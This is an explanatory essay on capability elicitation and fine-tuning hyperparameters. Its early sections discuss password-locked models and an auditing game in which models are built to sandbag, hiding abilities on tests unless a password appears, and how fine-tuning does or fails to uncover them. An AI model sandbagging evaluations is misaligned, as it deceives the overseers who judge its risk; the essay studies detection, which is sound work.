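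Without good demonstrations, researchers can use reinforcement learning if they can recognise a correct answer. This training often restored most of the performance on code and critiques. It worked less well on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. A model locked into producing random text never improved. Reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to reveal an ability when the model initially performs poorly, which is also when people suspect that the ability is missing.

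These experiments probably overstate how easily fine-tuning reveals an ability. The lock was a simple rule that depended on a password, and the researchers had specifically trained the hidden behaviour, which may have made it easier to recover. They tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock as models locked afterwards. They did eventually unlock, but a fixed budget chosen for the easier models might have been too small to unlock them.

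### A later test with opponents

In the 2024 experiments, the people hiding the abilities weren't trying to defeat fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over sandbagging, which means concealing ability during a test. One team built five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password. Another team had to find the sandbagging models. In the first phase, this second team could not train the models, and it judged only one of the five correctly, partly because odd prompts also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging.

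In the second phase, the team could fine-tune. For each task, it chose one correct solution written by Claude, trained the model on it for many epochs, and kept the epoch with the best score. This raised Cedar above its password score every time. Oak's ability was hidden on only one task, a set of hacking exercises that required tools, and the team ran out of time to fine-tune Oak on it. When the researchers did this after the contest, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

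The password had improved Oak's score on that task by only 13 points, so the training did more than remove the lock. Innocent models also gained up to 10 points on ordinary tests, and choosing the best epoch by its evaluation score inflates such gains. On noughts and crosses, almost every model rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could repeat winning moves. These gains make it harder to tell whether a model was hiding an ability, and the team still judged only two models correctly. They matter much less for an upper bound, which remains valid even if some teaching raises the score.

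Fine-tuning can also miss an ability when it uses only related tasks, as happened with Oak. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and training on science questions raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 points. Oak underperformed only on the hacking exercises, and training on other tasks did not raise its score on them. One demonstration from a set of reasoning puzzles raised Oak's score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not improve its hacking score. Someone who had fine-tuned Oak only on related tasks would have seen the training work on those tasks and wrongly concluded that Oak lacked the hacking ability.

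Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models for statistical guarantees. Training on the right task worked on both of the contest's locked models, but even if the two were a random sample of hidden abilities, two successes out of two would show with 95% confidence only that the method's success rate is at least about 22%. Both came from the same Llama model, and the researchers warn that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that arises in other ways.

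### A prompt format that fine-tuning did not overcome

Evaluators often assume that fine-tuning makes the exact prompt unimportant, since the model can learn whatever format they choose. Chess experiments in early 2024 tested that assumption by fine-tuning OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to choose good moves, with the game presented in two layouts. One layout put all the moves so far into a single block of standard notation, while the other put each move into a separate chat message, alternating between the user and the model. The researchers drew positions from about 6,800 games and counted how often the model chose an illegal move.

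Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves ranged from roughly 5% to just over 25%, depending on the prompt. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences due to wording, and five models trained with the single block chose very similar moves. Models trained with separate messages did not converge and still made more illegal moves. A related model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which continues plain text instead of answering chat messages, beat all of them without any fine-tuning. It made illegal moves in at most about 0.25% of positions.

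The researchers concluded that fine-tuning can't bound what other people might achieve unless it includes a search over formats. Others thought this claimed too much. A researcher who had worked on the password-locked models asked how many examples the chess models had trained on, whether anyone had searched for a good learning rate and number of epochs, and whether each result came from a single run. In the password experiments, fine-tuning had also been far too weak when the learning rate was wrong or there were too few epochs. OpenAI's fine-tuning service might also have used a very small LoRA. Another person replied that small changes in a fine-tuning setup often have large effects, so the result may reflect how hard it is to fine-tune well and have little to do with formats. On this view, a serious effort at fine-tuning could still plausibly bring out more than a serious effort at prompting.

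The objections are good, but they concern only the cause of the low score. A fine-tuning run that looked reasonable understated the model's chess ability, since the same model did better with another layout. An upper bound based on that run would have been false whether the layout or the settings caused the low score.

### When elicitation does give an upper bound

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what evaluators would have to establish for a particular deployment, where the model and the methods available to its users stay fixed. If the worry is that people will misuse the model, evaluators need to search for a good setup more effectively than those people would, but they don't need to find the best one possible. A team of 100 full-time experts can plausibly outdo a lone attacker, but not every researcher who might work on an openly released model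 in the coming years, so evaluators have to repeat the test as methods improve. Barnett and Thiergart accept this kind of argument in principle, though they doubt that current evaluations are thorough enough.

Capability is harder to measure when a model may perform worse in tests than in use. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on some tasks and measure it on others. Redwood Research divides the argument for trusting the result into three premises.

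If a model does worse than it could on the test tasks, the training tasks have to expose that underperformance too. Random sampling guarantees this only when there are many tasks. If evaluators have ten tasks and put five in each set, the only task on which the model underperforms may end up in the test set, so the model is never trained on it, as was the case with Oak.

Next, the training signal must penalise underperformance. Demonstrations do this only if they are at least as good as what the model could do on its own, as the locked models that learned from Llama 7B show. Even good human demonstrations may not be enough, because a model's best strategy can be one that no human would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Training the agents to work like the experts might well have made them worse.

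Finally, training has to remove the underperformance that it penalises. Redwood Research worries here about "boring failures", such as too few demonstrations or an optimiser that doesn't converge. Untuned settings belong in the same category. Even with perfect tasks and demonstrations, too low a learning rate can leave the model far below its best, as it did in Lee and colleagues' experiment with Gemma. A study that doesn't tune its training settings gives no reason to believe this premise, even if it supports the other two.

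Evaluators can gather evidence for all three with a stress test like the password experiments. They hide an ability in a similar model, apply the same procedure, and see whether it recovers the known ceiling. If it usually falls five points short, they can add a margin of at least five points to their upper bound. However, these models were made to underperform on purpose, and underperformance with natural causes may respond differently to training. The test also can't check for performance beyond what somebody has already observed, because there is no known ceiling to compare the result with.

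The search should cover more than training settings. In its protocol for elicitation experiments, the AI Security Institute recommends running a pilot study, checking for glaring failures, using tools properly, and trying prompting techniques that might help. It cites research in which better elicitation improved models by the same amount as using five to twenty times more training compute.

### How evaluation reports describe the shortfall

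Some institutions state how their method lowers the scores. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens and uses a simple scaffold, and it says this understates what the models can do. In a separate set of simulated network attacks, it allowed up to 100 million tokens and expected still more to help. In one small example, GPT-5.5 fully solved five of the six longest tasks under the 2.5-million-token limit and solved the sixth on every attempt when the limit was removed.

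AISI keeps the limit because it makes results comparable over time. Without it, the models succeed so often that their time horizons can't be calculated. If a model passes a test, even the best possible search can't produce an upper bound from it, because the test contains nothing the model can't do. METR had this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's estimated horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, was 12 hours, but the upper end of the 95% interval was 60 hours. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that Anthropic's own tests for a higher risk level were also no longer informative for that model, so the company relied on a survey of 16 of its researchers.

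OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls its evaluations "a lower bound on potential capabilities" and says that more prompting, fine-tuning or longer runs could bring out more. On 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90.00%. These scores imply 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and 6 other errors. The adjusted score is the highest the model could have reached by answering the questions it refused, but better elicitation might also have fixed some of the six errors.

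On this test the correction moved the model across the threshold, and OpenAI treated it as highly capable in biology. OpenAI also concluded that it need not treat GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" in biology, its most severe category, because the model stayed on the safe side of the threshold on all four current tests for that category. To reduce the risk of missing something, it gave models tools on several of the tests and also ran versions that don't refuse on three of them. But the conclusion still treats the scores as upper bounds, although its own document describes them as lower bounds. On one test the model scored 0.528 against a provisional threshold of 0.600, so that result is reassuring only if better elicitation would have added less than 0.072.

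## Why two lower bounds do not give a ranking

Suppose that models A and B score 70% and 66% on a task after fine-tuning with the same settings. If both scores are valid lower bounds, A can reach at least 70% and B at least 66%. Both statements would still be true if B could reach 74% and A could not exceed 70%, so they don't show which model is better.

### Subtracting the tuning gaps

A model's capability C is its score s plus its tuning gap g. For two models,

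C_A − C_B = (s_A − s_B) − (g_B − g_A)

Model A's measured lead over model B is real only if it exceeds B's tuning gap minus A's, where a model's tuning gap is how far its untuned score falls below its best. A fair comparison needs equal gaps, and shared settings don't guarantee them, though researchers often defend such settings as fair because every model gets the same treatment. If both models fall 20 points short, the gaps cancel and the order is right, but if one falls 8 points short and the other reaches its best, the order may be wrong. The measured lead isn't a lower bound on the true lead, because the difference between two lower bounds can be above or below the true difference.

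For example, let A do best at a learning rate of 0.0001, where it reaches 70%, and B at 0.00001, where it reaches 74%. Away from its best rate, B loses 8 points times the square of the distance, measured in factors of ten:

s_B(η) = 74 − 8 · (log₁₀(η / 0.00001))²

At a shared rate of 0.0001, B is one factor of ten from its best and scores 66%. A appears to lead by 4 points, but B's gap is 8 points and A's is zero, so B is really 4 points better. If A's score falls off in the same way around its own best rate, the choice of shared rate can produce almost any result:

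| Shared learning rate | A's score | B's score | B's apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 62 | 74 | +12 |
| 0.000032 | 68 | 72 | +4 |
| 0.000056 | 69.5 | 69.5 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 70 | 66 | −4 |
| 0.001 | 62 | 42 | −20 |

Every score in the table is a valid lower bound, but only the second row gives the right difference between the models, because its rate is equally far from both models' best rates and lowers each score by 2 points.

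A larger test doesn't help. With 500 independent questions per model, the standard error of the difference between 70% and 66% is about 2.9 points, so the lead could be due to chance. With 50,000 questions per model, the standard error would be about 0.3 points, and the result would be highly significant but still put the models in the wrong order.

### The loser needs the careful sweep

To show that A is better than B, researchers need a lower bound on A's capability that is higher than an upper bound on B's. One good run of A gives the lower bound, but finding an upper bound on B takes a thorough search.

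The effect of a tuning mistake therefore depends on which model was tuned badly. If the researchers tune A badly and it still beats B, their conclusion stands, although A's lead looks smaller than it is. If they tune B badly, A can appear to lead when it doesn't. A claim that A beats B therefore requires a careful sweep of B, even if the run of A was careless.

Researchers don't know in advance which model will lose, but they can train each model once and then sweep hyperparameters for whichever is behind. In the example, B is behind at 66% to A's 70%, and a sweep raises B to 74%. Now A is behind, so they sweep A as well. It stays at 70%, and they can say that B is better. With five models, researchers must carefully sweep the other four to claim that one is the best, but only the model in question to claim that it is the worst.

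The asymmetry also applies to lucky results. Choosing the best of 20 runs by test score inflates a model's result. If this is done for the model claimed to be worse, the inflation makes that claim harder to establish, so a model that still trails is probably worse. If it overtakes the other model, the researchers need fresh test data, because the inflated score now belongs to the winner.

Researchers who propose a new method have an incentive to tune it more than the baseline, which is one way new methods come to look better than they are.

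### Recurrent models and a missed learning rate

A dispute about model designs shows how large the error can be. Transformers, the design behind most language models, use attention, which compares each symbol in a text with the earlier ones. The computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. Recurrent models process the text in order and store a summary of limited size, called the hidden state, so their computation grows only in proportion to the length. Researchers wanted to know whether recurrent models retain less information from the text.

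In one test, associative recall, a model reads a string of pairs such as K 3 T 8 M 5, then sees M again and has to answer 5. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) used a harder version with many queries per string and a vocabulary of about 8,000 symbols. Two-layer Transformers solved it in every setting, while recurrent models seemed to need a hidden state about as wide as the string was long.

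Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, suspected that poor tuning had exaggerated the difference. They trained small models from scratch in more than 3,000 runs, using about 20,000 GPU hours. The strings ranged from 64 symbols with 4 pairs to 512 symbols with 64 pairs, and the models came in six widths, from 64 to 2,048. For every combination of design, width and string length, they swept the learning rate and used three seeds.

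Transformers with two layers did well over a wide range of learning rates. For Mamba and Hyena, two designs that the paper groups with the recurrent models, accuracy was near zero at most rates and then jumped almost to its maximum within a narrow window. The learning rates in the earlier study's grid could fall outside that window. When Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the original code with the original grid, Mamba struggled with long strings. With a finer grid, it solved them even when its hidden size was much smaller than the string length. (Mamba wasn't in the original paper, although a blog post described some experiments with it.)

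The same grid of learning rates can search one model far less thoroughly than another. If a model trains well only within a twofold range of learning rates, and that range is equally likely to fall anywhere relative to the grid points, a grid with one rate per factor of ten has a log₁₀ 2, or 30%, chance of hitting it. Two rates per factor of ten raise the chance to 60%. A model with a hundredfold range trains well on either grid. The same sweep is therefore stronger evidence about the second model's best score than about the first's. In this dispute, the weaker evidence was about the model that lost the comparison.

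Tuning did not remove the whole difference. Hyena, for example, remained well behind Transformers at small widths. That result is more convincing than the original one because it held after a careful search for Hyena's best learning rate. But the paper tuned only the learning rate, with weight decay fixed and the batch size set by the string length, so some of the remaining difference could come from inadequate tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto argue that the two designs differ mainly in how easily they train, not in what they can express. Their results support this better for Mamba than for Hyena.

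Theory can sometimes provide the upper bound without a sweep. Okpekpe and Orvieto cite an analysis by Jelassi and colleagues of the task of copying a string, which found that the hidden size a recurrent model needs grows in proportion to the string's length. If a hidden state can't hold the string, no learning rate will help. On the copying task, Mamba again succeeded only in a narrow window of rates, but its shape mattered too:

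| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Matching parameter counts by adding layers makes the Transformer the clear winner, while matching them by adding width gives a tie. In recall with only one layer, the order reverses. Mamba reaches 99% and the Transformer 2%, and widening the Transformer doesn't help. Anyone ranking the designs therefore has to state which depths and widths they allow.

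These tasks are artificial, and the paper does not establish whether the same thing happens in ordinary language modelling. Not all recurrent models have such a narrow window of workable learning rates, either. A newer one, DeltaNet, was about as tolerant of different rates as a Transformer. But the effect in Mamba is almost certainly real. Choosing the best of several rates by accuracy on 3,000 test strings might inflate a score slightly, but it can't turn a failure into near-perfect recall.

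### Ten small models against GPT-4

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Land*, fine-tuned ten small open models, with about 2.5 to 8.5 billion weights, on 31 tasks each. Their employer, Predibase, makes software for running many fine-tuned models at once. All 310 runs used one recipe: LoRA with rank 8, a learning rate of 0.002, an effective batch size of 16, and 2,500 updates. The researchers didn't tune the recipe for individual models or tasks because they wanted to compare the models' "intrinsic capabilities" under consistent conditions. They gave GPT-4 simple instructions and at most one example, without fine-tuning it.

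On a scale from 0 to 1, the best small model for each task averaged 0.756 and GPT-4 averaged 0.661. Of the 310 fine-tuned models, 224 beat GPT-4 on their task. (Choosing the best of ten models separately for each task flatters the small models a little. The best single one, Zephyr, averaged 0.742.)

The untuned recipe for the small fine-tuned models does not weaken the claim that they beat GPT-4, because they win even without tuning. The weak point is GPT-4's side of the comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores on three of the same benchmarks, GSM8K (mathematics problems), HellaSwag and WinoGrande (both common sense). The prompts included five or ten examples and, for GSM8K, step-by-step reasoning.

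| Benchmark | GPT-4, prompted by Zhao and colleagues | Best small fine-tuned model | GPT-4, prompted by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37.3% | 56.9% | 92.0% |
| HellaSwag | 80.5% | 83.4% | 95.3% |
| WinoGrande | 83.2% | 84.0% | 87.5% |

GPT-4 loses on all three with simple prompts but wins on all three with better ones. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI tested an earlier version of the model and the scoring details may differ. The later version scored 82.9% on the programming test HumanEval, against 67.0% in OpenAI's report, so it was not weaker at everything. GPT-4's pretraining also included part of GSM8K's training set, but the small models had trained on that set too. GPT-3.5, an older and generally weaker model, scored 62.2% on GSM8K in the same study, far above GPT-4's 37.3%, which is another warning sign.

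Almost half of the small models' average lead comes from three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19, classifying legal documents, and naming the topics of Reuters articles. GPT-4 scored 0.014 on the Reuters task, which is almost certainly below its ability to tell what an article is about. The small models had seen thousands of examples of the labels the test expected, and a few more examples in GPT-4's prompt might have given it much of the same information.

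The results do support the narrower claim that these small models, after fine-tuning, beat GPT-4 with a simple prompt on most of the tasks. This is useful to a company that would otherwise use GPT-4 in that way, but it doesn't show that the small models are more capable at those tasks. Webb (2025) goes further in *Small Fine-tuned Models are All You Need*, a blog post for a company that sells fine-tuning, and asserts that small fine-tuned models can outperform models "like GPT-5" by a huge margin. The post's main evidence is this study, which tested neither GPT-5 nor a well-prompted GPT-4.

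GPT-4 won on six tasks. Its weak prompts don't undermine the claim that it is better at these, but that claim requires a careful sweep of the small models' settings, which they didn't get. On HumanEval, GPT-4 led the best small model by 40 points, and better settings probably wouldn't have closed that gap. But it led by only 0.2 points on a set of yes-or-no questions, 1.1 on database queries and 3.2 on science questions. On a 71-question pronoun test, its 5.7-point lead amounts to four questions. Tuning, or even a different seed, could change any of these last four results.

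### The ranking among the ten

Zhao and colleagues also rank the small models, with Zephyr and Mistral at the top and the Gemma models at the bottom. The low-ranked models show clear signs of failed training. After fine-tuning, the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B fell from 65.7% to 25.8% on science questions, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Three Gemma models and Llama 2 7B all scored exactly 49.3% on WinoGrande, where guessing between two options would give about 50%. We would expect such identical scores if each model had learned to give the same answer every time.

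The researchers suggest that known bugs in the Gemma software may be to blame. Those bugs can't explain the Llama score, however, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B reached 75.4% on the same task. The learning rate may also be to blame. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, a newer, smaller Gemma model fine-tuned with the same learning rate and batch size got almost no answers right. The LoRA settings may have differed, so this is only weak evidence. Whether the cause was a bug or a bad setting, we can learn little from the scores about what Gemma can do.

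The failures are large enough to change the ranking. The base version of Gemma 7B scored near chance on four well-known benchmarks where Mistral 7B did much better. If it had matched Mistral on just those four, its average would have risen from 0.645 to 0.704, above GPT-4's 0.661 and Llama 2 7B's 0.696. The summary table gives the instruction-tuned version an average of 0.656, but the detailed results yield that number only if the untrained score replaces the fine-tuned one wherever fine-tuning made the model worse. The fine-tuned scores alone average 0.629, the lowest of the ten.

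Even the order at the top could easily change. Zephyr beat Mistral 7B by 0.010 on average, and about 0.007 of that comes from one task, writing database queries, where Zephyr scored 0.896 and Mistral 0.669. Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral, so it would be surprising if Mistral couldn't learn the task nearly as well. Someone who plans to use this exact recipe can use the ranking to choose a model, but it isn't a ranking of the models' capabilities.

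### Measuring the cost of borrowed settings

Researchers can measure part of the tuning gap directly by training a model twice, once with settings that suit another model and once with its own. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, call the difference transfer regret. If L_B(h) is model B's loss with settings h, and h_A and h_B are the settings tuned for A and B, then

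transfer regret = L_B(h_A) − L_B(h_B)

A positive value means that using A's settings made B perform worse. The sweep for B may have missed the best settings, so B's full tuning gap can be larger than its transfer regret.

Chen and colleagues compared a standard Transformer with several variants. One was deeper. Another, Operator-1, was the same size as the standard model but rescaled its internal signal and added back an earlier one between groups of layers. Loop-2 and Untied-2 did this too, and also passed the signal through the middle group of layers twice, Loop-2 with the same weights both times and Untied-2 with separate weights for each pass. The researchers trained each small model from scratch on a billion tokens, both with the standard model's settings and with settings tuned for that design, and compared their losses (lower is better).

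| Model | Loss with the standard model's settings | Loss with its own settings | Transfer regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.3275 | 3.3279 | −0.0003 |
| Deeper | 3.2869 | 3.2772 | 0.0098 |
| Operator-1 | 3.3135 | 3.3057 | 0.0078 |
| Loop-2 | 3.2777 | 3.2704 | 0.0072 |
| Untied-2 | 3.2697 | 3.2563 | 0.0133 |

The standard model's two runs used the same settings, so their difference of 0.0003 gives a rough idea of the noise. The regrets of the other models are at least 20 times larger. (The paper's text puts the upper end of the range at 0.026, but the largest value in its table is 0.0133.)

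Operator-1 beat the standard model by 0.014 with borrowed settings and by 0.022 with its own, so borrowing had hidden more than a third of its advantage. The standard model lost this comparison even though it was the only one with well-tuned settings, so correcting the error would not have changed the result. A similar shortcut had the opposite effect when Chen and colleagues kept each design's small-model settings for larger models. The standard Transformer's performance was hurt most, and several variants looked better than they should have.

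The five models have the same order in both columns of losses because the leads that shrank with proper tuning were larger than the differences in regret. The smallest lead between neighbours under the borrowed settings is 0.008. Loop-2 led the deeper model by 0.0092 under those settings, but the deeper model's regret was 0.0026 larger, so proper tuning reduced the lead to about 0.0068. Shared settings can thus give a correct ranking when the models are similar and the leads are large enough.

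A lead of 0.002 between two of these designs would be much less secure, because their regrets differ by up to 0.006. Regret can be far larger for less similar designs. On the recall task, Mamba could lose nearly all of its accuracy if given a learning rate that works well for a Transformer. A study that hasn't tuned its models can't just subtract transfer regret, because measuring it requires the settings that the study didn't search for. Chen and colleagues searched for them in two rounds of sweeps, with up to 144 runs per design.

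## How the best fine-tuning settings differ between models

A shared fine-tuning recipe distorts a comparison when it suits some models better than others. Several groups have swept the learning rate separately for many models. Their results suggest that a shared recipe is less of a problem for comparisons across model sizes than for comparisons across training methods or lengths of pretraining.

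### Model size

Thinking Machines Lab used its 14-model sweep of the Llama and Qwen families on Tulu 3, a collection of instructions with good answers, to fit a formula for the best rate. Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters*, a guide for users of the company's fine-tuning service, gives the current version:

best rate = 0.00005 × M × (2000 / H)^P

H is the model's width, the number of values it uses to represent each token. M is 1 for full fine-tuning and 10 for LoRA, and P is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. If one model is four times as wide as another, its best learning rate is about 10% lower in the Qwen family but 66% lower in the Llama family. A rate tuned on a small Llama model would therefore be about three times too high for a Llama model four times as wide.

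O'Neill and colleagues found no such trend for LoRA. Each run in their sweep trained a Qwen or Llama model for one pass over 5,000 examples of data from business customers. The best learning rate for LoRA stayed at about 0.001 from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. For full fine-tuning, it was near 0.00003 and may have fallen slightly as the Qwen models grew. The table compares these rates with the formula's.

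| Source and model | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.00053 | 0.000053 |
| Formula, Qwen3-32B | 0.00046 | 0.000046 |
| Formula, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00049 | 0.000049 |
| Formula, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00029 | 0.000029 |
| O'Neill and colleagues, all nine models | 0.001 | 0.00003 |

For Llama-3.1-8B, the two sources give almost the same learning rate for full fine-tuning, but their LoRA rates differ by a factor of 3.5. The length of the runs may explain part of this. LoRA's matrix B starts at zero, so changes to A have little effect at first, and short runs need a higher rate to compensate. Thinking Machines Lab suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under about 100 steps, and O'Neill and colleagues' runs with batches of 64 lasted only 78 steps.

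The two groups also used different learning-rate schedules, with Thinking Machines Lab keeping the rate constant and O'Neill and colleagues letting it decay. When O'Neill's group tried a constant rate of 0.001 on one model, the loss was higher in all six comparisons, by 0.045 nats on average. (A nat is the unit of loss when it is computed with the natural logarithm, and lowering the loss by 0.01 nats makes the correct token about 1% more probable.) Anyone who uses their best rate without the decay will therefore probably get a worse result.

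Their grid was also coarse, with neighbouring learning rates about three times apart. Each best rate could therefore be off by a factor of almost two, and the ratio of 33 between the best rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning could be anywhere from about 10 to 100. The formula gives a best rate 1.7 times lower for the 8B Llama model than for the 1B model, a difference such a grid could easily miss.

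However, small errors in the rate raise the loss only slightly. O'Neill and colleagues found that using 0.001 for every LoRA run raised the loss by less than 0.01 nats compared with choosing the best rate for each. They also tested that rate on a type of model they hadn't used to find it, a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It was the best rate in 13 of 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. Thinking Machines reports that its formula gives losses within 0.5% of those from an exhaustive sweep. These results are good evidence for sharing a rate across model sizes, as long as it gives close to the lowest loss for each size.

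A shared learning rate that is too high harms larger models most. At 0.003, Llama-3.1-8B was no better than before fine-tuning in all 16 combinations of dataset and batch size, while the two smaller Llama models failed in only 8 of 32. A study that used this rate for all three could easily rank the largest model last. Zhao and colleagues used a shared rate of 0.002, which may have ruined several of their ten small models. That rate is between O'Neill and colleagues' best rate and 0.003, though Zhao and colleagues used different LoRA settings.

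O'Neill and colleagues work at Baseten, which sells fine-tuning, as does Thinking Machines, so both companies have a commercial interest in a rule that saves customers a sweep. Baseten's datasets contain only answers that passed the customer's own evaluation, so they are probably cleaner than most. Both studies cover only Llama and Qwen, and Thinking Machines' *get_lr* function, which looks up the recommended rate, returns an error for any other family.

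O'Neill and colleagues found that the best learning rate hardly changed between batch sizes of 8 and 64, but a single rate may not suit all batch sizes elsewhere. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with Gemma, the best rate rose more than fivefold between batch sizes of 16 and 128.

The pattern differs for other training methods. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), the best learning rate doubled from 0.000002 for a 1B Llama model to 0.000004 for a 3B one, so a rate tuned on the smaller model would be too low for the larger. The best rate also depended on how the researchers summarised the benchmarks, and it differed between two of their summary scores at every Llama size. With the new optimiser in *TACO* (2026), by contrast, a single rate was best for every model from 1.3 billion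 to 32 billion weights on two simple classification tasks. Researchers can't assume that the best rate falls with size, or that it stays the same, without a sweep using their own training method.

### Training method

LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, whether the right ratio is 10 or 33. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* warns that people often keep their full fine-tuning rate when they switch to LoRA and then conclude that LoRA works poorly. Using LoRA's best rate for full fine-tuning could ruin the run.

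With well-chosen learning rates, full fine-tuning and LoRA perform so similarly that even a small error in the rate can affect the comparison. Full fine-tuning reached a loss at least as low as LoRA's in all 72 of O'Neill and colleagues' matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. At the recommended rates, the average difference was 0.008 nats for the smallest Qwen model and 0.003 for the largest. Using one full fine-tuning rate for every model raised the loss by 0.0048 nats on average, about as much as the difference between the methods. For their first full fine-tuning run on an 80-billion-weight model, the researchers used 2.6 times the rate their own rule gave. They had to lower it before the result came within 0.003 nats of LoRA's.

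Each optimiser also needs its own sweep. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with the newer Muon. Muon reached a slightly lower loss on all four datasets, but its best learning rate was about a third of AdamW's, and its loss rose quickly above that rate. If both had been run only at AdamW's best rate, Muon would have looked worse.

### Adapter rank

How the software scales LoRA's correction determines whether the best learning rate depends on the rank r. The correction is sBA, where the factor s is α/r in the usual formula. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, calculated how much one training step changes a layer's output when r and the width n are large. They simplified the optimiser so that each trained number moves up or down by exactly the learning rate η.

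In ordinary LoRA, where only A starts random, the correction works like r parallel channels, each made of one row of A and one column of B. Training moves all the channels in directions that reduce the loss, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. The change in the output per step is proportional to the larger of two terms:

s · η · r  and  s · η² · r · n

The term with η comes from the change in B alone, and the term with η² from changes in A and B together. If the output changes too much per step, training becomes unstable, and if it changes too little, the model hardly learns. At useful rates the term with η² is the larger, and keeping it constant gives

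η ∝ 1 / √(s · r · n)

If s is the same at every rank, quadrupling the rank halves the best learning rate. If s is proportional to 1/r, as in the original version of LoRA with a constant α, the best learning rate stays the same at every rank. Some software makes s proportional to 1/√r instead, in which case raising the rank sixteenfold halves the best learning rate.

Many researchers set α to twice the rank, which fixes the scaling s at 2 but makes the best learning rate depend on the rank. A rate tuned at rank 16 will be about four times too high at rank 256.

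Chen, Villar and Hayou tested the predictions by trying learning rates that increased by factors of two, on models that included Llama-3.2-1B and a three-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a constant s, the best rate generally fell as they raised the rank from 4 to 1,024. Doubling the best rate could sharply raise the loss or make training diverge, so researchers who used one rate for every rank could wrongly conclude that high ranks are harmful. With s equal to 1/r, the best rates for different ranks were typically within a factor of two of each other. Thinking Machines Lab found the same between ranks 4 and 512. O'Neill and colleagues held α at 32 when they compared ranks, so they could reasonably use a rate of 0.001 throughout.

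The rule is different when B starts with random values and A starts at zero. If s is 1, the best learning rate no longer depends on rank, and it falls with width in the same way as the best rate for full fine-tuning. In most of the experiments, the two best rates were nearly the same. Researchers who plan to fine-tune a model fully could therefore search for the rate with this form of LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources.

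The theory is less useful for comparing models of different widths. For ordinary LoRA with s equal to 1/r, it implies that a model four times as wide needs half the learning rate for LoRA and a quarter of the learning rate for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab found that width affected both rates equally, and O'Neill and colleagues found that it had almost no effect on the LoRA rate. The calculation assumes one trainable layer and one training example, while real models of different widths also differ in depth and pretraining. The theory's predictions about rank have much better support, because researchers could change the rank without changing the rest of the model.

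### Length of pretraining

Models of the same size and design can respond differently to fine-tuning if they were pretrained for different lengths of time. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) studied this with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights whose developers released copies saved during pretraining. The later copies were better before fine-tuning. But after fine-tuning on the Anthropic-HH conversations, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on science questions. Overall, it fell to the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

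Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining. A shared recipe can't explain it, because they tuned the learning rate separately for each copy. They also averaged three fine-tuning runs. But they chose the rate that did best on the fine-tuning task, which isn't necessarily the best rate for keeping older abilities.

In one study, researchers pretrained small models of 15 million to 90 million weights on between 4 billion and 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on six tasks. At any fixed learning rate, fine-tuning worsened predictions of general web text more in models with longer pretraining. At high rates, this damage eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining, and loss on the fine-tuning task could get worse too. Comparing models at a shared learning rate therefore puts those with the longest pretraining at a disadvantage.

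Tuning the learning rate for each model removed only part of the problem. With very long pretraining, fine-tuning loss still worsened on two of the six tasks, and predictions of general text worsened on four. Springer and colleagues explain this by how quickly the best rate falls as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates keep both the new task and older abilities from getting worse. If it falls slowly, the new task may still improve while older abilities suffer, and if it doesn't fall at all, both eventually get worse. A rate below the best one can protect older abilities, but the model then learns less of the new task.

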